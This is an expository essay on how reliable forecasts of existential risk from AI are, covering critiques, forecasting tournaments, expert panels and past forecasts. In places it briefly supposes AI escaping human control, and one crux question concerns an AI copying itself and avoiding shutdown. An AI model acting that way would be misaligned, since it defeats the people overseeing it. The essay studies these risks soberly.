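Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century physician was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid because he was spreading it himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between. Organisations that warn of disasters face a milder version of this problem. If the disaster does not happen, they cannot easily tell whether the warning prevented it or the danger was never there.

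Experts are usually better at some judgements in their field than at others. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters do better on routine temperature and rain than on hail, and that auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be poor at spotting fraud. An AI evaluator who tests new models every few months gets regular feedback on some judgements, such as which tasks a model will manage, but none on others. Confidence is no guide to which judgements are good, because it often depends more on how consistent the information is than on its quality. Flimsy, repetitive evidence therefore tends to make people too sure of themselves.

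Longtermists can object that these conditions concern intuition, whereas they rely on explicit argument. An astronomer can indeed estimate the danger from asteroids without having seen a large one hit the Earth, but the astronomer has a theory and a great deal of data.

### Three routes to a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by subjective judgement backed by a record of success. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

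Induction needs a reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. A car insurer uses the accidents of similar drivers, and different choices of data might change its estimate by 20% or so. Choosing a reference class is harder in geopolitics, where Tetlock noted that forecasters could treat Greece's possible exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction from AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or whether it would escape control. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current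 systems and not the future ones that people fear.

Deduction can work without a close precedent if the theory is good enough. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Several forecasters of when human-level AI will arrive assume that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, then guess how much a brain uses. Even if they were right on both points, we couldn't tell from this whether people would lose control of the AI.

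Careful people who have studied the question for months still give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, so a policymaker would want to know whose judgement to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good forecasting record, the usual basis for trust, is almost no evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster's habit worsens the average score by about three ten-millionths of a point, while luck moves individual scores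 by tenths of a point. Telling the two forecasters apart would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, it would still take about a hundred million.

The example is about exaggerated risks, but the same arithmetic applies to understated ones. A forecaster who rounded every risk below 1% down to zero would lose exactly as much on the Brier score as the one who rounded up. The logarithmic score does treat them differently, because the penalty is infinite for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this tempts unsure forecasters to err on the high side.

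They oppose using extinction probabilities to justify coercion. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to forecasts of nearer events such as AI's economic effects, where a good record does count for something. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is close to Estlund's requirement, and from it they conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

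### Refusing to estimate

Hickman replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are also forecasting when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and asks by how much. A government that declines to put a number on the risk still has to decide whether to act, and its decision will make sense only if the probability falls within some range. In the earlier example with invented numbers, rejecting the delay because it would cause more deaths than it prevented would mean assuming that the risk is below 1.25%, and leaving that assumption unstated would make it harder to criticise.

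Hickman also values estimates because people can learn from how they change. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and another at one in a million, and both say that an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day would worry them. The first person expects such an attack and would barely change their estimate if it happened, while the second does not expect it and would have to change theirs a great deal. They therefore disagree about whether the attack will happen, which events can settle, even though nobody can score their views on extinction.

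Narayanan and Kapoor's best defence is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That rule is reasonable when the people being restricted risk only themselves. But a company training a dangerous model would put everyone else at risk, so Brennan's principle against undue risk places some of the burden on the company. Narayanan and Kapoor give strong reasons not to treat any group's estimate of the risk as settled. Those reasons don't show that the risk is low, and they apply equally to a confident estimate of one in a million and a confident estimate of 10%.

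By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had set out a broader position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They criticise AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same and so see slower progress as the main way to keep people safe. They favour a broad portfolio of defences in which society's resilience is central and alignment is only one part. They have also founded a research organisation, STABL, which plans to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research.

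Emphasising resilience reduces the need to agree on the probability of extinction, since a power grid that can withstand attack is worth having whether that probability is 0.01% or 10%. Deciding whether resilience is enough still requires some view of how likely unrecoverable outcomes are, because societies can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction. STABL's tests could help by giving people on all sides some of the feedback that extinction forecasts lack.

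### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp object to the field's dominant school as well as the numbers. Both worked in the field, Kemp at Cambridge and Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They call this school the "techno-utopian approach" and describe it as resting on three pillars. The first is transhumanism, the view that there is value in humans becoming, or giving way to, enhanced or digital beings with longer and richer lives. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that the right action produces the most total well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better. The third is strong longtermism. They present the approach as an ideal type and accept that not every publication that uses it explicitly supports every part.

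Bostrom classed as existential any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. By that definition, if humanity lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if it had died out in a nuclear war. Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, looks more neutral, and he proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential, or know when humanity is safe from them, without already having some idea of what that potential is.

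They argue that most people alive do not share these values. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. They acknowledge that a minority view can be correct, but argue that it is risky to let one unusual moral outlook define the dangers facing everyone. They also object that rich donors and a few elite universities give this outlook more influence than its popularity would.

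Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's methods. The field tends to list hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI, and ask whether each could kill everyone. Climate scientists and disaster researchers also study who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are and how the response might make things worse. For example, a modest volcanic eruption can do enormous damage if it hits vital infrastructure. Cremer and Kemp think the field's approach favours speculative dangers such as AI, because scenarios are harder to rule out when few facts are known. They also accuse the field of treating technological progress as unstoppable, and cite the 1976 treaty against military weather modification as a case where states seem to have stopped such progress.

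That last charge fits the field less well than it did in 2021, now that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* have asked the government to slow automated AI research.

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the science of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of which futures are worth having. They want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and adopt the risk methods of other fields. Above all, they want the group of researchers to be more varied, and they want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge policy recommendations before anyone adopts them. They draw on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that large and inclusive groups can outperform a wise few.

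### What the movement replied

Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum and prompted a long argument. In one of the most popular replies, a user called Rubi said the paper covered too much and ignored obvious counterarguments. According to Rubi, it called for considering bans on dangerous technologies without giving the case for "differential" development (speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones), and it praised democracy without discussing how future generations could take part. Cremer answered that the paper was meant to list open questions, much as a research agenda does, and that differential development had little peer-reviewed support. Rubi's point about bans is still fair, since readers cannot judge whether bans are better without hearing the case for the alternative.

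Another commenter thought the paper misrepresented Bostrom, who had only asked what would follow if the vulnerable world hypothesis were true and had discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer replied that readers' likely interpretation mattered more than Bostrom's intentions, and pointed out that he had published the idea in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. The paper should have made it clearer that Bostrom's argument was conditional, but an author who addresses policymakers has to expect them to act on the argument.

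Another objection was that it is hard to support stopping a technology while opposing powerful global institutions, because rival powers such as the United States, China and Russia would be unlikely to give up scientific advances without strong international coordination. On this view, researchers treat AI progress as inevitable because they doubt that such coordination will happen, not because they want a techno-utopia.

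The charge that longtermists hold unrepresentative values is weakest when applied to extinction itself. People who care about duties to children, virtue or those now alive have reason to prevent it, as Cremer and Kemp accept. They deny only that these views also support concern for trillions of possible future people. Longtermists therefore speak to a nearly universal interest when they warn that AI may kill everyone, but not when they warn that humanity may never settle the galaxy.

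A small field also doesn't necessarily dominate anyone. Few people study volcanoes, and few object that volcanologists are unrepresentative of the public. Cremer and Kemp anticipated the argument that scholars are not decision-makers. They answered that existential risk researchers were deliberately gaining political influence, and gave the example of a think tank that brought the researchers' advice to the British government. The comparison with volcanologists holds as long as these researchers only estimate how likely an event is, but it starts to fail when they also decide which futures count as disasters and how much freedom to give up to avoid them.

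### Shared donors, friends and ideas

Cremer's post made a more serious allegation, that some of the paper's more than twenty reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent its publication because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. The funders who replied on the forum said it was not. MacAskill offered to help fund in-depth criticism of longtermism, the head of EA Funds said that it wanted to support such work, and a commenter wrote that whoever had predicted anger did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These replies are creditable, but they cannot settle the matter, because researchers who believe that criticism will cost them a grant may keep quiet even if they are mistaken. One participant wrote anonymously for that reason. Several commenters also discussed a real difficulty for donors, who should not have to fund bad work, when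 people find it hard to separate bad work from work whose conclusions they dislike.

Social life may shape beliefs about AI risk more than money does. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then spend their days with others who think the same. In the AI safety community, they write, a high "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster) has become a way of showing commitment. They offer this as a reason for suspicion but do not measure the effect. Similar suspicions apply to employees of AI companies, whose salaries and shares may give them reasons to prefer a low estimate.

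Members of the movement also disagree about how far to follow its best-known thinkers. When one forum user objected to treating MacAskill as a leader whose opinion counted for more, another replied that MacAskill had thought about the issues longer and knew more about what was going on. Following a well-informed person is often sensible for an individual, but it makes the group's agreement weaker evidence that the group is right. Averaging the estimates of 20 forecasters removes most of the error if their errors are independent and similar in size. But if the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5, the average is only about as reliable as that of two independent forecasters.

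Shared donors and friends are a reason to look for distortion, but they do not prove it, since people may also agree because the evidence is good. Researchers could test for distortion by recording newcomers' estimates before they join and following them for years, which would help separate the effect of joining from differences in who joins. They could also compare signed estimates with anonymous ones, or send grant reviewers proposals of equal quality that reach opposite conclusions. If many people's estimates shifted suddenly after a prominent thinker changed their mind, with no new evidence, that would suggest deference. If well-informed outsiders with no ties to the movement reached similar figures after studying the same material, there would be less reason to suspect distortion. On questions that events do settle, distortion should show up as repeated errors in the same direction.

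## What forecasting tournaments show

Some numerical forecasts made by people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger can now be checked against events. The largest collection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The others were domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether those who were right about the next few years held distinctive views about the rest of the century.

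### The tournament of 2022

Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and refined both with teammates over four stages. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded accuracy on near-term questions and gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. For dates after 2030 they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. But superforecasters beat the experts on reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting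 other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together. Their scores may therefore reflect how well they knew each other's views rather than how well they understood the risk.

The overall medians for 2100 below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI medians are from Hadshar.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
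|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically. It makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when there is no risk that events will embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who spend their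 time with others who share their fears might well make that mistake, although the sceptics were just as hard to persuade.

The format probably caused some of the stalemate. Participants recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, wrote an account that the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organisers had spread the arguments too thinly over 59 questions.

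Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among experts, who already had considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

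The disagreement mattered less when participants were asked how they would allocate resources. Both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various risks. The superforecasters thought a 0.38% risk was enough to justify more research. It would be much harder to justify imposing large burdens on other people on the basis of the same estimate.

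### Who the experts were

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. This could explain some of the gap between the groups, but the medians are not reported separately for attendees and non-attendees. The groups also differed in knowledge, reasoning habits and persistence, with 51% of the experts dropping out compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed for the whole tournament, which lasted months, may be unusual in other ways too.

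One result suggests the experts were not just repeating the views of the movement's best-known people. Their median estimate for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, more than five times the 0.1% that Toby Ord gives in *The Precipice* for an existential catastrophe from the same cause over a similar period. Existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, so Ord's estimate should be the higher of the two if the experts agreed with him.

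The institute's main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for several of the studies described here when it was called Open Philanthropy. The results have not been flattering to the funder. The institute publicised the finding that skilled forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI below half a per cent, which it would be unlikely to do if it were set on making longtermists look prescient. The funder's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions and participants, especially in the smaller study that followed the tournament.

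### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that groups of participants were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is about the difference between a median performer and a slightly better one, and could easily be due to chance.

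Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, especially the superforecasters. Three questions concerned standard tests of AI models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). A fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. This happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to each actual outcome.

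| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts also thought these results unlikely. If ties to the movement had led them to exaggerate what AI would soon be able to do, their forecasts should have been too high.

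On climate technology, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters and were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Specialists may simply tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and in AI that tendency happened to be right.

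Individual members of both groups did no better than two rules that need no expertise, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend will continue. Both did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The rules would be poor at predicting a sudden break with the past, which is what people who fear extinction worry about, but the tournament provides no evidence that anyone is good at predicting such breaks.

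Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than belonging to either group did. There was weak evidence that the median beat simply forecasting no change, but not that it beat extrapolating the trend. This supports consulting a mixed panel rather than whichever group seems most impressive. It does not show that any crowd will do, because a sample of educated members of the public scored far below the participants, at about the third percentile.

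### One gold medal

The Olympiad question shows how much a single result can and cannot settle. The outcome counts as 1, because an AI did reach the standard, so the Brier scores are:

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955
- Domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

Lower is better, so the experts won, but both scores are terrible. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

A likelihood ratio measures more directly how far the result should shift a reader's trust between the two groups. It divides the probability one group gave to what happened by the probability the other gave, which here is 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally on the pace of AI should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79%. Had no AI won gold by then, the ratio would have been 97.7 ÷ 91.4, or about 1.07 in the superforecasters' favour. When both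 groups consider an event unlikely, its absence does little to distinguish them because both gave that outcome a high probability, but its occurrence can favour one group strongly.

Multiplying the ratios for all four AI results gives about 65 to 1, which would be close to decisive if the results were independent. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so the right figure is well below 65, though probably above 3.7.

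None of this shows that the experts' estimate of extinction risk is better. The medal would support that estimate only if the experts had given the medal a better chance because they thought extinction was more likely, and people can expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill anyone. If both groups agree that an early gold medal is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not, the experts' estimate rises from 3% to about 5.8% and the superforecasters' from 0.38% to about 0.76%. The experts' estimate is still nearly eight times the superforecasters'.

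The participants' own answers fit this pattern. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or change the world as much, would arrive by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. So even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

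The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The most obvious kind of track record therefore doesn't help decide whom to trust about extinction. An excellent record on elections and wars gives neither a sceptic nor an alarmed AI researcher a better claim to be believed. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

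### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a collaboration between eleven people who were very concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and searched for "cruxes", questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

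The concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. A negative finding would reassure the concerned group, because several more years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Averaged over both outcomes, learning the answer would narrow a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage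 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

The effect is small because even an informative answer leaves people close to their original estimates. In an example from the study, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. If it does, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if not, it falls to 0.41%. A concerned person who puts the risk at 25% would consider the sceptic complacent either way. Participants also expected to be influenced by whether their peers changed their minds. This could be a sensible response to new information the peers had seen, or simple deference.

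Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the deadlock. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

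The case for emergency powers depends heavily on when the danger is expected. Ordinary politics has plenty of time to deal with a danger four centuries away, but if it is twenty years away, there may be no time to build the institutions that would make a response legitimate. Some sceptics nonetheless thought their own estimates warranted action, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

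The 20% figure does not show what AI experts in general believe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants because those participants were worried. That was a reasonable way to find people for a debate, but not to measure how common their view is.

### A standing panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's next and much broader project, a survey known as LEAP that began in June 2025 and is to run monthly for at least three years. Open Philanthropy and an individual donor, Craig Falls, supported the survey. The paper's co-authors include Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, and Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI.

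The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also reports that 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each question comes with background data and a rule for deciding the answer. The organisers tie pay to accuracy with a "proper" scoring rule, under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is one such rule. If someone thinks an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

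The organisers listed people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, then adjusted the results for differences between those who responded and those who did not. The adjustment left the main findings unchanged, but it could only use characteristics the organisers could observe, which rarely include membership of a social movement. LEAP's reports break the experts down by profession and not by ties to effective altruism, so readers cannot compare experts with and without those ties, which is the comparison that matters most here. The policy specialists come from a wide range of organisations, including Brookings, RAND, the industry critics at AI Now, and GovAI, which grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If ties to effective altruism strongly affected forecasts of AI's progress, the policy group's forecasts would probably differ from the others, but the professions hardly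 differed. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between them (8%) were statistically significant, not far above the 5% expected by chance. The same may not be true of forecasts of extinction.

The experts expected faster progress than the public did and much slower progress than the heads of AI companies. Superforecasters were slightly more conservative than the experts. In an early headline, the institute wrongly reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, and a forecaster could answer 23% whether certain of that share or merely guessing. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the mistake, and the institute corrected its report.

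By autumn 2026, AI had progressed faster than several of the forecasts predicted. Todd (2026) compares them with the outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student several days each. It reached 94% by September 2026. Most panellists thought that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, succeeding four times out of five. It could do so by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. The experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in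 mathematics. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

Todd is a panellist and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, so he is hardly neutral, though he counts his own forecasts among the failures. He had given only a 7% chance of a Millennium solution by the end of 2027. Early scoring is also biased towards finding forecasts too slow, because a forecast for 2030 can be proved too slow in 2026 but can't be proved too fast until 2030. Questions whose dates have passed avoid this problem, and forecasts on those were also too slow, but sometimes only modestly. Most panellists had expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

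One-year forecasts can be rather accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a separate survey and found that the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and one other test, fairly close for two more, and 20 percentage points too low for a test of hacking skill. Accuracy seems to fall as forecasts look further ahead, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to forecast the century.

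Specialists disagree about what the misses mean. After talking to staff at the institute, Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that some see a single large mistake that shows up in many places because AI's abilities tend to rise together. They would expect forecasters to do better in future. Others suspect that AI is an exception to the usual rules. Superforecasters normally begin with how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the case at hand. In AI, better forecasts have come from people who reasoned from the big idea that more computing power reliably yields more capable models. If the second explanation is right, longtermists deserve credit for taking that idea seriously early on. The panel's questions rarely cover extinction, however, so its results would support credit only for foreseeing how fast the technology would move.

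LEAP may eventually show who learns from such mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists for the first time answered a question repeated from the opening round. Repeating questions lets researchers follow the same people as evidence comes in, which neither earlier study could do for long.

### Forecasters for hire

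Research from 2015 found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. During 2026, AI systems caught up with superforecasters on questions of this kind.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, which includes questions drawn from economic data and prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines the answers of several models. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs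 came second and fifth in the seasonal contest, which has hundreds of entrants.

The announcement of parity drew objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench last made predictions in 2024, so improving machines are being compared with an old human score. Good Judgment maintains the official list of superforecasters and has an interest in their reputation, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for the autumn. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that no entrant on the market questions, human or machine, had clearly beaten the market price that the organisers supplied. Matching the superforecasters on those questions may therefore take little more than staying close to that price. Metaculus also runs live quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI systems. According to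 *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the professionals won each of them by a large margin and were still ahead of individual systems in May 2026, though the machines were steadily improving. The newsletter Telling the Future (2026) compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author, who had doubted AI forecasters a year earlier and now works with a company that makes them, thinks the machines' great advantage is stamina. One machine read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

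Whatever the exact ranking of human and AI forecasters, skill at short-range forecasting is no longer scarce. A legislature can cheaply buy good probability estimates for next year's events without giving a foundation, a safety institute or a team of superforecasters a say in its decisions. Any group that claims influence because it forecasts better than others now has to show that it is better at something AI systems cannot yet do.

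Policy usually depends on conditional questions, such as how much a delay in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe. When the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before Astral Codex Ten's report, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, and the researchers still thought them inferior to top superforecasters in November 2026. Nobody knows how well the systems forecast decades ahead. Like human forecasters, they have also tended to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Astral Codex Ten asked whether a system could do better if told to assume the rapid timelines of MIRI or the AI Futures Project. The institute's researchers replied that it just raises its estimates for every question about AI, without working out what those timelines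 would imply.

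## How these organisations' own published forecasts have fared

Longtermists published their best-known forecasts in essays and long reports rather than in tournaments, chose their own questions and often graded the results themselves. This makes the forecasts harder to score than the tournament answers, but the record goes back much further, to the late 1990s.

### The early record

In 1999, when he was about 20, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. Two years later he predicted that his own small team would build a smarter-than-human AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected these failed forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He also included Yudkowsky's side of a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky argued that one small project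 might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world through better ideas, without much computing power. Progress since then has been fairly gradual and has mostly come from companies with vast computing power.

Garfinkel, who took the danger from AI seriously, complained that many effective altruists gave great weight to Yudkowsky's very high estimate of it without considering this record. Yudkowsky objected that he had long ago disowned his earliest writing, which is a fair defence of the nanotechnology forecast but doesn't apply to the 2008 debate. Garfinkel also acknowledged that he had picked examples unfavourable to Yudkowsky. A fuller list would include Yudkowsky's forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad. In an exchange with Paul Christiano that began in 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, while Christiano, who expected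 smoother progress, settled on 8%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one on how fast AI would progress.

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most elaborate early forecast in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She tried to predict when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the training would need by comparing it with processes in nature. These ranged from one human brain's computation while growing up to all the computation by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which is about 10^17 times larger. She weighted the comparisons, then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how quickly algorithms would improve and how much companies would be willing to spend. Her median date was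 around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Neither date has arrived, but people can already check some of the inputs. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed to a quarter, while halving every eight months cuts it to less than a hundredth. Cotra therefore seems to have underestimated the rate of progress for the input that was easiest to measure, and the speculative comparisons with brains and evolution remain untested.

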